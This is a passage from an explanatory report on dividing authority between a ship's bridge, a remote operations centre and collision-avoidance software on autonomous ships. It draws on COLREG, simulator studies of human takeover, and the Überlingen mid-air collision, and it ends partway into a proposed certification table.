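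The software's proposal can also change during the discussion. The planner that Jose and colleagues studied would recalculate eight times in 40 seconds, so people could be arguing about a track it had already dropped. Their interface partly addresses this by simulating the encounter ahead of time and showing the proposed manoeuvre and the reason for it before the decision is due. This gives the supervisor time to absorb the explanation.

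Waiting can still be sensible if the crew has a reason to wait and sets a limit. At 6 miles, the crew could give the other ship until 5 miles to begin the turn promised by radio. This would take three minutes and leave more than six and a half in which our ship could still turn and pass a mile clear. If the other ship had not clearly altered course by 5 miles, our ship would turn. This is much safer than waiting until everyone agrees, but it is legally weak because Rule 7 treats any doubt about the risk of collision as a risk and Rule 16 requires early action.

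### The other ship may act first

The calculation so far assumes that the other ship keeps its course and speed, but Rule 17 lets it manoeuvre once our ship appears to be failing to act. The other ship's crew cannot see whether our crew is arguing or has not noticed the danger.

Governments deliberately gave the stand-on ship this freedom. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the 1972 rules would let the ship act somewhat earlier than the previous rules did, and would require it to act at close range. In the US inland wording, printed in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*, that duty arises when the ships get too close "from any cause", which includes a disagreement with a ROC as well as a broken rudder.

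An early move by the other ship can help. If both ships turned 60 degrees to starboard at the same moment, they would pass more than twice as far apart as if only ours turned. But two reasonable actions can also cancel each other out. Suppose our ship slows from 12 knots to 6, as the software proposes, and the other ship's officer, tired of waiting, slows from 16 knots to 8. The relative velocity is now (−8, −6), which points along the line between the ships, so the CPA is zero again. The ships have twice as long before they collide, but each crew may think its action has solved the problem.

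The practical deadline is therefore our last chance to turn or the moment the other crew stops trusting our ship to give way, whichever comes first. Our crew cannot calculate when that trust will end. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that a system can predict what a person steering another ship will probably do, but that acting on the prediction may still be too risky. This limits their method in the encounters where a dispute is most likely. For situations without a reliable deadline, Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest either setting a fixed time after which the software alerts the operator, or having someone supervise continuously. Continuous supervision is safer when another crewed ship is approaching, because a fixed time would be little more than a guess at how long the other officer will wait.

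### Why splitting the difference can fail

A compromise made to save time can leave the ships passing closer than either original proposal would. Half of the officer's 40-degree turn and half of the software's drop to 6 knots make a 20-degree turn at 9 knots, which at 6 miles would give a miss of only about 1.35 miles. One reason is that a slower ship moves sideways more slowly after it turns, so slowing down reduces the benefit of turning.

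The compromise is also harder for the other crew to see. A modest turn combined with a gradual loss of speed may not look like avoiding action, and the other ship's officer might then manoeuvre as well. Turning a little now and a little more later is also hard to see, and goes against Rule 8.

If one person wants to pass to the left of a fishing boat and another wants to pass to its right, both courses may be safe, but a course halfway between them leads straight to the boat.

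## Can people intervene in time?

In simulators, navigators are fairly good at judging whether to interrupt the software in a simple encounter, even with only a minute or two to decide. They do worse in complicated traffic, when they have several ships to watch, and when they have only 20 seconds. Nearly all the evidence comes from small groups, and none of the experiments below involved two people arguing over a manoeuvre.

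### How long it takes to take over

In the example crossing, a dispute that begins at 3 miles has to end within about 40 seconds. Someone who is watching the ship but not steering it may need half that time just to take control. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggested that takeovers would take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

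Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested what people can do in such short periods. Their 32 participants, a mix of navigators and gamers, monitored simulated vessels for either 5 or 30 minutes and then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. They all did this twice, first with the automation detecting the problem and handing over control, and then having to notice the problem without help and take over.

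Participants performed worse with 20 seconds than with 60, and worse without a decision-support system. The length of the monitoring period affected how bored they were but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

Everyone did the handover first, so practice may have hidden some of the difficulty of spotting a problem unaided. The experiment also varied five factors with two settings each, which left about one participant for each of the 32 combinations. That is enough to compare people who had 20 seconds with those who had 60, but not to learn much about how boredom and a short deadline work together.

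Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) studied that combination in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. In a virtual experiment based on *milliAmpere2*, an autonomous research ferry, operators took over to avoid collisions. The researchers then built a Bayesian network, a model that links conditions such as boredom to the probability of an error. The time available had the largest effect on takeovers, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator had received a warning beforehand. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with the available time, and experience had no significant effect. The two papers share four authors and test similar conditions, so they may draw on the same trials, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

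A deadline of 20 or 60 seconds rewards quick reactions, but deciding whether a large turn will endanger a fishing boat also takes knowledge of COLREG and of what other crews tend to do. Quick reactions alone are therefore not enough evidence that a gamer could replace the officer of the watch.

The finding about boredom is also limited because it comes from a 30-minute trial, while a watch at sea commonly lasts four hours. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, describes a 1950 experiment in which people watched a clock for occasional skipped seconds. Their performance fell sharply after about half an hour. In a more recent comparison of day and night work, remote operators became steadily sleepier, and their sleepiness peaked after about an hour and a half by day and two hours at night. A 30-minute trial therefore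 ends at about the point where operators may start to struggle.

On a crewed ship, a master who is not on the bridge may have to take over. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. They reasoned that an ordinary ship is already autonomous from the master's point of view, since it runs without the master until an officer calls.

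The masters said that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. Nine estimated five minutes, and the longest estimate was ten. Their experience made no difference to their estimates. The ship in our example needs 8.4 minutes to turn and pass a mile clear. Even with no time for discussion, its officer would have to call an average master when the other ship was at least 3.8 miles away, or 4.5 miles away if the master needed five minutes.

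The masters estimated that, in the most stressful call they could remember, they took 3.1 minutes to respond and had 8.1 minutes available. If those 8.1 minutes were the time to collision in the example, the master could still order a 60-degree turn, but the ships would pass only about half a mile apart. Collision avoidance was the most common reason for these stressful calls. Wróbel and colleagues think this may mean that officers had called too late, since masters have dealt with such encounters many times.

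Of the 37 masters who rated the handover in their most stressful case, 27 found the officer's briefing effective, but only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective. A master who takes over directly from software has only the alarms and messages to rely on, at least at first.

These figures were recalled rather than measured, and the averages combine masters who were asleep with masters who were at a desk. They suggest that the ten minutes assumed earlier for a sleeping master is cautious but not unrealistic. A remote master already in the ROC would not have to walk there but would still need time to understand the encounter.

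### One operator and several ships

MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships, suggested that one operator could look after six vessels. The operator would actively check each for five minutes and then monitor all six passively for half an hour. Arholm points out that the project's report marked the results as inconclusive and did not explain how the project had arrived at this arrangement or tested it. While the operator checked the other five ships, the sixth would go 25 minutes without close attention. The ships in the example take 18 minutes to go from 6 miles apart to a collision, so the operator could miss the whole encounter unless an alarm went off.

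Arholm had thirteen men with some navigation experience watch one, three or six vessels in a prototype control centre at MARIN. Each man completed four simulated scenarios. The first was uneventful, to build trust in the automation, and the other three contained deliberate incidents. Arholm recorded reaction times and how close the ships came to each other, and asked the participants to rate their workload and their situational awareness, or grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. Those watching three or six vessels reported lower awareness and a higher workload than those watching one.

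Arholm concluded that the interface did not support awareness of more than one vessel. But each group had only four or five people, aged 21 to 72, and they were using the first version of the system, so better screens might have helped. People are also poor judges of their own awareness, because they cannot report what they did not notice.

The later experiment by Veitch and colleagues is stronger evidence, because they assigned the conditions at random and assessed how people performed. People performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. The researchers did not test two, so a flag state cannot use this result to decide how many ships a remote operator may safely supervise.

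*Foundation models on the bridge* proposes a way to give the operator more time to intervene without reducing the number of ships they supervise. When the system raises an alert, a vision-language model (software that interprets images and text together) either suggests one cautious manoeuvre, with a short reason, or makes no suggestion. The operator can still override it immediately. The method is meant to make supervising several vessels feasible, but the evaluation used only one, so it did not test the method where it is most needed.

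A dispute makes the problem worse. If the remote operator in the example is responsible for three ships, then while the operator argues with our ship's bridge, nobody at that console is watching the other two.

### What explanations add

Early tools of this kind advised the person steering. Aylward (2022), for instance, had 19 Swedish navigators try a Wärtsilä system that suggests changes of course or speed based on the surrounding traffic. In several later experiments, the software planned the manoeuvre and the navigator approved it or objected. That decision is difficult without knowing what the software has detected and why it prefers one track to another. Researchers use the term "transparency" for showing navigators this information.

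In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested how transparency affected 34 navigators' awareness, workload and performance as they interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment's layers of information later inspired a display designed by Jose and colleagues, who cite the experiment when they suggest that explanations add workload because people have more to process. Interpreting a display is only part of intervening, because a navigator who fully understands a proposal may still take control too late.

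Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. They measured three levels of situational awareness: noticing what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict. But the layers did not improve all three levels evenly, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

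That tendency is a serious drawback if the software carries out its plan unless someone objects. A clear picture of what the ship is about to do may reassure the supervisor that no decision is needed. The layers people liked best are also not necessarily the ones that would help them catch a mistake.

In 2026, Jose and colleagues went further, using contrastive explanations to show why the planner chose one manoeuvre over another. Their method compares the proposed track with an alternative, identifies which of the planner's penalties most favours the proposed track, and describes that advantage in terms a navigator would use, such as the distance at which the ships will pass.

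In the example, the display could show the fishing boat as the reason for slowing down, but it would not show the radio promise. Such an explanation can be accurate about why the software acted and still omit the fact the remote operator is relying on.

Four experienced officers watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre in each. They could pause and rewind, although the researchers reminded them that time would be short in reality. Their ratings afterwards, on scales from 0 to 10, were generally positive for the explanations and for having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the display gave them enough information to decide, and their answers suggested a higher workload.

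The benefit of explanations seemed to depend on the traffic. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the track on the chart was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times in complex encounters with several ships. One participant suggested that they may be more useful on large, heavy vessels, where a choice is harder to reverse.

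Every trial included explanations, so the study cannot show whether the officers would have decided differently without them. The software also had perfect data on the other vessels' positions. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

When to show an explanation is still an open question. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025, maps unsafe human actions mainly to handovers and emergencies, when people have the least time to read. The map shows where errors could arise, not how often they do. The review proposes a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when.

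Jose and colleagues suggest letting the supervisor ask for an explanation instead. This avoids clutter, but a supervisor who has not noticed anything wrong has no reason to ask. A sensible compromise would be to show the main reason automatically whenever the software rejects the textbook manoeuvre, and the rest of the explanation on request.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Long before the first remote ship trials, research in other fields had found that people rely too much on automation. Arholm summarises a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, in which people with an automated aid did worse overall than people without one once the aid began to fail, even though they had been warned in training not to trust it completely. In a 1994 experiment, professional pilots were more prone to over-reliance on automation than students were, although the task had nothing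 to do with flying. In a 1993 experiment, the more reliable the automation was, the less likely people were to notice when it failed.

Arholm also reports a similar finding from a 2018 maritime study by Pazouki and colleagues. Some of the 12 participants received specific training, and all but one of the others missed a failure that set off no alarm. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason not to count on supervisors to catch errors that the software does not detect.

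Madsen and others later tested both kinds of mistake together. They put seven senior deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, in a full bridge simulator of an 80-metre container ship in a Norwegian fjord. The eight encounters came from real traffic around a ferry crossing. When the system raised an alert, the student came onto the bridge and saw the proposed track as a dotted line on an electronic chart, with no reasons given. The manoeuvre began one to two minutes later unless the student intervened. Some proposals were dangerous or poor. Three experts had independently assessed the encounters beforehand.

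The students did well when the traffic was simple. In one encounter, all seven correctly intervened. In another, five intervened although the software's plan was sound. That encounter included a ferry that gave way to a large cruise ship when COLREG required it to keep its course and speed. Two of the unnecessary interventions led to a close encounter that the students did not notice, and in interviews afterwards they still believed they had handled the situation adequately.

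The students varied widely in how often they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight encounters, catching every bad proposal but also overriding several good ones. Another intervened only twice. How well the students thought they understood the software was unrelated to how often they were right, so asking supervisors whether they understand what a system is doing would be a poor test before approving it.

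Several students agreed with the proposed manoeuvre but intervened unnecessarily because they wanted to start it sooner. A "do it now" button would prevent overrides that are only about timing. In the example, an officer who accepted the software's plan to slow down but thought it was waiting too long could press the button without taking control from the ROC.

The students needed to intervene in half of the 56 runs. No flag state would approve software that was wrong that often, so the students had far more reason to distrust it than a real supervisor would. If the 1993 finding applies to ships, supervisors of a reliable system would make fewer unnecessary interventions but miss a larger share of its rare mistakes. The students were also new to the system and saw mostly difficult encounters, so their error rates would not carry over to a normal voyage.

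Surveys describe how navigators expect to behave. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed maritime professionals and students still images of two encounters, one clear and one ambiguous. Participants were asked to imagine being a master whose officer had called them late. They described what they would do, then saw advice from a "maritime assistant" with scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

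The 66 people who finished tended to reject statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements of trust. Their trust was no different in the ambiguous encounter. Neither older nor more experienced participants were significantly more distrustful. Most participants disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

This last answer is not evidence of either healthy independence or stubbornness. The assistant always gave correct advice and the participants' own decisions were mostly correct too, so they had little reason to change their minds. Another 100 people opened the survey without completing it, and those who finished may have been more interested in the technology.

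In their written comments, participants worried about faulty sensors and false satellite positions, but most of all about junior officers who would rely on the assistant and never learn to judge traffic themselves. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". The earlier experiments give that fear some support, though the pilots' results suggest that senior officers may also rely too much on the assistant.

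### When people disagree with each other

The third encounter in the study by Jose and colleagues, in which the supervised vessel met two others head-on, came closest to a real dispute. Three of the four officers declined the software's proposal. They wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that breached a COLREG rule. The fourth accepted the proposal, and one participant said the comparison with an alternative had made it easier to accept in that encounter.

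All four had management-level qualifications and the same information, and they still split three to one. If two of them had been on a bridge and two in a ROC, they could have had a dispute much like the one in the example. The three who declined also wanted to settle matters by radio, which is what the remote operator has tried to do. One officer in the study considered alternatives with a speed reduction unnecessary, because navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they must. An officer with that habit might dismiss the software's proposal to slow down before looking at the reason for it.

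But each officer decided alone, without facing objections from the others, and the software could not respond or persist when an officer disagreed with it. The students in the fjord simulator could also overrule the software without persuading anyone. These experiments measure whether one person can spot a bad plan, which is necessary for settling a dispute, but they don't test how people settle one.

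*Foundation models on the bridge* describes a 2024 simulator study by Hodne and colleagues, which found that people trusted a conversational system communicating by marine radio less than they trusted a human officer. People might therefore give an argument less weight when it comes from software than when a remote operator makes it.

*Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025) treats teamwork, the division of roles, trust and accountability as factors in decisions about uncrewed ships. Lynch uses interviews and structured methods for predicting errors to work out design principles before the systems exist. These methods can identify where misunderstandings are likely within a team, but they cannot measure how long the team will take to resolve them.

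The evidence therefore cannot show whether an officer would give way to a remote operator, whether a remote operator would back down when the officer could see the danger directly, or how much either would defer to the software when its recommendation matched the other person's view. It also does not show that naming one person in advance to have the final say shortens the argument, although that is a reasonable expectation.

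Researchers could test this fairly easily in a simulator. In each pair, one participant would see the fishing boat and the other would hear the radio promise, while the software would propose slowing down. Half of the pairs would have a written rule on who decides, and the rest would have only an instruction to cooperate. The researchers would record how long each pair took to give the ship a final order, and how close it then came to the other ship and the fishing boat. Some pairs should also get a rule that lets the person with worse information decide, because a quick decision by the wrong person could be more dangerous than a slow one.

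## Should the software ever have the last word?

Software should not have the last word while a person who can see the danger is able to steer. Under the MASS Code, the software may start a manoeuvre without approval, but the master should be able to stop it. On an uncrewed ship that has lost its data link, nobody can stop the software, so it already has the final say. Airline pilots must follow their collision-avoidance system's instructions even if a controller on the ground contradicts them, but that rule depends on conditions that ships do not yet meet.

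### From advice to a locked rudder

Software can have four levels of authority over a manoeuvre. In the example crossing, it proposes slowing down.

| Arrangement | What happens in the crossing | Compatible with the MASS Code? |
|---|---|---|
| The software advises | The ship holds its course until a person acts | Yes |
| It acts after consent | The ship slows once a person approves | Yes |
| It acts unless stopped | The ship slows after a set time unless a person intervenes | Yes, if people have enough time and a working override |
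| It acts and cannot be stopped for a time | The ship slows, and the controls stay locked until the danger has passed | No |

The second and third arrangements produce opposite results when people can't agree, though they may look almost the same on a screen. If the software needs consent, the ship stays on its course while people argue, but if the software acts unless stopped, the ship slows down. Whoever chooses the setting therefore decides in advance what the ship will do in a deadlock.

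Older classifications of autonomous ships do not answer this question. *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS* lists the four degrees of autonomy that IMO once used: crewed ships with decision support, remotely controlled ships with seafarers on board, remotely controlled ships without them, and fully autonomous ships. A ship of the second degree could have any of the four arrangements in the table. DNV's categories come closer because they separate decision support from supervised and full autonomy, according to Ocean News' *DNV Launches Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships Class Notations*.

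A temporary lock conflicts with two IMO recommendations: that the master have the means to intervene when necessary, and that an override work immediately. A flag state may waive the chapter containing the second when it approves a ship, but the first is among the principles that IMO intends for every MASS. Arguing that intervention isn't "necessary" while the software is avoiding a collision would leave the software to judge when the master is needed, which is unlikely to be what IMO meant. On a crewed ship, a lock would also be hard to reconcile with the binding SOLAS rule on immediate manual steering.

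### When nobody answers

In the uncrewed version of the example, the master can order a turn only while the link works. If the link fails, the ship may have to enter a fallback state. IMO recommends that the ship's response avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment, and that designers be able to test it. The ship should have more than one independent fallback state if the risk assessment requires it. The record attached to the ship's certificate should give the order in which the ship tries them.

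The MASS Code has no standard list of fallback actions. A ship might slow down, stop and hold its position, continue along its route, or anchor, but each option has limits. Holding position usually takes thrusters, and an ordinary cargo ship with one propeller will drift. Anchoring requires fairly shallow water and a low speed. Continuing may be sensible on an empty ocean, but in the example it leads to a collision unless the software keeps avoiding other ships.

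Stopping is sometimes the safest choice, but turning can leave a wider gap when the ships are already close. Suppose our ship slows steadily and needs a mile to stop from 12 knots. If it starts stopping when the ships are 3 miles apart, the other ship will cross about 0.8 miles ahead. If it starts only when the link fails at 1 mile, the gap will be about 150 metres, less than the length of many cargo ships. A 60-degree turn to starboard at that point, allowing a minute for the ship to respond, would leave about 500 metres.

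Stopping can also spoil a manoeuvre by the other ship. Suppose that, at 3 miles, the other ship turns 37 degrees to port to pass astern, as promised by radio. If our ship keeps going, they will pass about 1.1 miles apart. If our ship immediately begins to stop and takes a mile to do so, they will pass 0.8 miles apart, and if it can stop in half a mile, only 0.4. Stopping faster brings the ships closer together because the other ship is steering for water that ours was about to leave.

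If only the link to shore has failed, the fallback response should normally keep collision avoidance running and wait until the traffic is clear before slowing or stopping the ship. If the cameras and radar have failed too, the software has little basis for a turn, and reducing speed may be the best it can do.

The designers also have to decide what happens to an order the master gave just before the link failed. If the ship is halfway through the master's turn and the software reverts to its own plan to slow down, the ship would combine the two manoeuvres, which can leave less room than either alone. It would be safer to finish the turn unless the software detects a new danger.

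A failure ashore can affect several ships at once. Øie and colleagues recommended that all the ships under a control centre enter "minimum risk conditions" if the centre becomes unavailable. They also recommended that a critical event on one ship automatically trigger the same response on the others, and suggested an emergency stop button for the whole fleet. These measures are safe only if each ship's response suits the traffic around it. Otherwise a fault on one ship could make others stop in front of vessels that expected them to keep moving.

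The software may also run unsupervised for a while on a ship with a full crew. In June 2026 the Korean company Avikus and its partners began studying whether a 325,000-tonne ore carrier could sail the open ocean with nobody on the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. They will consider crew response times in deciding when someone must be there. Until someone reaches the bridge, in practice nobody can stop software that is designed to act unless stopped.

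### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev airliner was flying west with 69 people on board, and a DHL Boeing 757 was flying north with two pilots and cargo. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

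One controller in Zurich was handling the two aircraft and a delayed Airbus, moving between two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict warning on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him but could not get through. These details come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

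At 21:34:49, 43 seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later they received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev was already descending, and its copilot objected, "It says 'climb'". The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The controller repeated his order, then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

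The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, but the controller did not hear them. The Tupolev's copilot objected again five seconds before the impact. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

Both crews had followed their training. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup", while DHL's manual clearly required its pilots to obey TCAS. Documents also conflicted on who was in command of the Tupolev. The airline's papers named the commander, but the national authority's rules indicated that it was the instructor beside him. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command, and noted that nobody in the cockpit had said TCAS took priority over the controller.

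The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, had already given that answer in its 1997 training objectives, which said a pilot should follow TCAS in such a conflict. ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this after the accident. But its rules also preserved a pilot's "best judgement and full authority", so neither crew had departed from them, according to FlightGlobal.

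There had also been warnings before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001 a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Just after the crew began descending, they received a TCAS instruction to climb. They kept following the controller, and narrowly avoided another airliner with a dive that seriously injured nine people. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, described another case in which a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. EUROCONTROL staff were still preparing the bulletin when the collision happened.

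ICAO then tightened its procedures. From November 2003, they required pilots to follow TCAS immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to its advice (ICAO, 2003). The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which gives the rule in UK law, also forbids the controller to try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict.

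The pilot still flies the aircraft and may refuse to follow TCAS if doing so would endanger it. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take precedence over TCAS. In the terms of the table above, TCAS only advises and doesn't lock anyone's controls, but the law requires the pilot to follow its advice over the air traffic controller's instructions.

A clear rule does not guarantee that crews will follow it, either. In 2011 a crew near Bern followed TCAS at first and then the controller, and two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. This account comes from a news summary of the Swiss investigation, posted on a pilots' forum by Squawk7777 (2013).

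### Why the rule works in the air

The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that if one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend. Each crew can therefore act without knowing what the other will do. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that a controller may not know that either crew has received an instruction. The controller may therefore contradict it by accident. According to FlightGlobal, the system also has more recent and more accurate data than the controller's radar, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

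TCAS also has a narrow task. It calculates the time to the closest point of approach, as ships' radars do, but it only has to choose a vertical movement. At high altitude it warns the pilots about 48 seconds ahead and tells them what to do at 35 seconds. The FAA describes the expected response as a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. The system can reverse its instruction if the first one is not working. Engineers extended this ability in 2008, after studying the collision and the Japanese near miss, because even in aviation a crew may do the opposite of what it is told.

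### What changes at sea

Ships have no equivalent agreement between their systems. Akdağ, Solnør and Johansen (2022), in *Collaborative collision avoidance for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found that very few studies of collision-avoidance software considered ships exchanging information, and those that did usually covered only autonomous ships using AIS. That restriction leaves out most of today's traffic, including the crewed cargo ship in the example and possibly the fishing boat.

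Without coordination, two well-designed systems may choose manoeuvres that cancel each other out, as when both ships slow down. Lighthouse (2023) found in simulations that changing a few settings in one algorithm changed what the ship did, and warned that other navigators might find autonomous ships hard to predict. Requiring every ship to obey its own software would therefore not make the ships' actions complementary.

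Engineers in Germany tried to adapt TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used in aircraft, for ships. *MTCAS* (Denker and Hahn, 2017) described a three-year project by five partners to develop a cooperative assistance system. According to the German Aerospace Center's (DLR) own description, also titled *MTCAS*, the system uses planned routes and past traffic as well as current positions, and suggests ways to avoid a collision. Even this project, modelled on aviation, therefore leaves the decision to navigators.

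COLREG also calls for more judgement than choosing between up and down. Our ship has to consider the fishing boat, the depth of the water and what the other crew will probably do. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities* (2025) notes that the regulations give no explicit order of priority for complicated encounters. It proposes a decision tree that ranks the rules and records which rules justified each manoeuvre. This would make software more consistent and easier to check, but the ranking would be the programmers' interpretation, and a court could disagree with it.

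The biggest difference may be time. Thirty-five seconds before the collision in the example, the ships would be 360 metres apart, and a ship that loses a minute in turning could do very little. To pass half a mile clear, our ship needs the order for a 60-degree turn about 4.7 minutes before the collision. Software given priority "in the last moments" would have to take that priority while people still had time to notice something it had missed.

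### The last few minutes

Software is most useful when people have stopped thinking clearly. The officer on the *Fitzgerald* ordered a turn to starboard, cancelled it within a minute and then ordered a turn to port. A system that had started the first turn and blocked the reversal might have prevented the collision. On the *Helge Ingstad*, the officer kept believing that a moving tanker was a fixed object, although a screen ashore showed the ships on a collision course. Software isn't affected by fear or by attachment to an earlier opinion, and it can compare dozens of tracks in less time than two people need to explain their views.

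The law also becomes more flexible at this stage. Courts call a situation "in extremis" once ships are so close that one of them can no longer prevent the collision alone. According to Professional Mariner, a ship may then depart from strict compliance with the rules if necessary to avoid immediate danger. The decision depends more on geometry and less on the legal subtleties that are hardest to program.

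But a lock also prevents the crew from correcting the software when it is wrong. If the software failed to detect the fishing boat and turned to starboard, an officer who saw the boat's lights would have no way to prevent a collision. The *Manawanui*'s crew were in a similar position when the autopilot held their ship on course for a reef, although they could have switched it off. The master of a ship with locked controls would be responsible for a manoeuvre that nobody could stop.

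A lock that stops people from overriding the software is hard to design because it should engage only when they are wrong and the software is right, and the software's confidence estimates depend on the same sensors that may have failed. Designing one that would have worked on the *Fitzgerald* is easy because we know how that encounter ended. The case against a lock is therefore stronger than the case for one, at least on a ship with someone on the bridge.

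### Limited powers for the software

A limited emergency manoeuvre would keep most of the benefit. If nobody had acted by a set deadline, the software would announce a manoeuvre and begin it, and the person in charge could still stop it with a single action. The trigger could be the "available manoeuvring margin" proposed by Du et al. (2020), which measures the space and time a ship still has to avoid a collision. This would work better than a fixed distance because a nimble ship can wait longer than a loaded tanker. Du et al. also point out that a stand-on ship may breach Rule 17 by acting too early and has fewer options if it acts too late, so its software would need a different deadline from a give-way ship's.

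Designers could also make the software refuse clearly dangerous commands. Huang et al. (2020), in *Ship Collision Avoidance for Human–Machine Cooperation (HMI-CAS)*, describe a milder design, which marks dangerous manoeuvres on a display and suggests the best manoeuvre, but lets a person override it. Refusing commands could stop the crew from making the only safe turn if a false radar echo made that turn look dangerous. Requiring a second, deliberate press would catch many slips and still let the crew make the turn. Neither refusal nor a second press would help in the example, because the remote operator proposes to hold course and speed, which gives the software no command to block. Only a deadline for action would deal with that.

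Ships could most easily adopt the part of the aviation rule that applies to controllers on the ground. Once a pilot reports following TCAS, the controller stops giving instructions that would change the aircraft's path but continues to pass on traffic information. A Company could likewise require that, once the bridge has begun an avoiding manoeuvre, the remote operator in its ROC not try to reverse it until the other ship is past and clear. The operator would still tell the officer at once if the other ship began to turn to port.

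## What must flag states and classification societies settle in advance?

Before a flag state certifies a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), it should require a single approved document that names who decides on an avoiding manoeuvre when the bridge, the remote operations centre (ROC) and the software disagree. The MASS Code recommends many documents that could include this information, but none of its model forms has a space for it. A ship could therefore pass every survey without anyone having settled who decides.

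### What the law of the sea asks of a flag state

Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires every state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships flying its flag. The state must have a qualified surveyor inspect each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. It must also ensure that each ship is in the charge of a suitably qualified master and officers who know and observe the international rules on preventing collisions.

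Article 94 requires a flag state to conform to "generally accepted" international regulations. Da Luz points out that the MASS Code cannot simply be equated with those regulations, because it is non-mandatory. Whether a flag state follows the Code therefore does not by itself determine whether it has met its duty under article 94. He treats the Code as a common framework for judging whether a master ashore still has the control that the article requires.

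Other states can do little in the short term if they doubt that a flag state has effective control of a ship. Heidar (2026), in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, reviews the case law of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, of which he is president. In two cases the Tribunal refused to let a state disregard a ship's nationality on the grounds that the ship allegedly had no "genuine link" with its flag state. It has not yet had to rule on how to ensure that a flag state is capable of effective control. A state with doubts can report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate. That could take months, so the flag state has to resolve any doubts about its control when it approves the ship.

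### Where the chain of authority is written down

IMO recommends five stages of approval, which may overlap: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant starts with a concept of operations and a high-level risk assessment. For preliminary approval, the applicant adds a summary of who does what, an analysis of where the ship departs from existing rules, and a test plan. Simulation may support a full-scale trial but should not replace it. During testing, the flag state can issue provisional certificates for a limited period and area.

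Several of the resulting documents deal with authority.

| Document | What it should settle | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Who or what performs each function, who supervises it, and from where | Whose decision stands if the two disagree |
| Task allocation summary | How people and systems divide tasks in normal, abnormal and emergency situations | How two people divide them |
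| Safe manning documents, one for the ship and one for the ROC | Which posts people must fill, on board or ashore | Which post outranks the other |
| Separate certificates for the ship and the ROC | That surveyors have inspected and tested both | Whether the documents behind them agree |

The task allocation summary is the best place for a rule on disagreements, even though its main purpose is to divide work between people and machines. It should accompany the record attached to the ship's certificate, and a copy of that record should accompany the ROC's certificate, so the bridge and the ROC would have the same text. The applicant should submit the summary again for final approval and after any relevant change, so that an outdated rule is less likely to remain in it.

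### An entry that would settle the crossing

The following entry would settle who decides in the example, where the officer of the watch wants to turn, the software proposes slowing down and the remote operator wants to hold course.

| Situation | Crew on board | Nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
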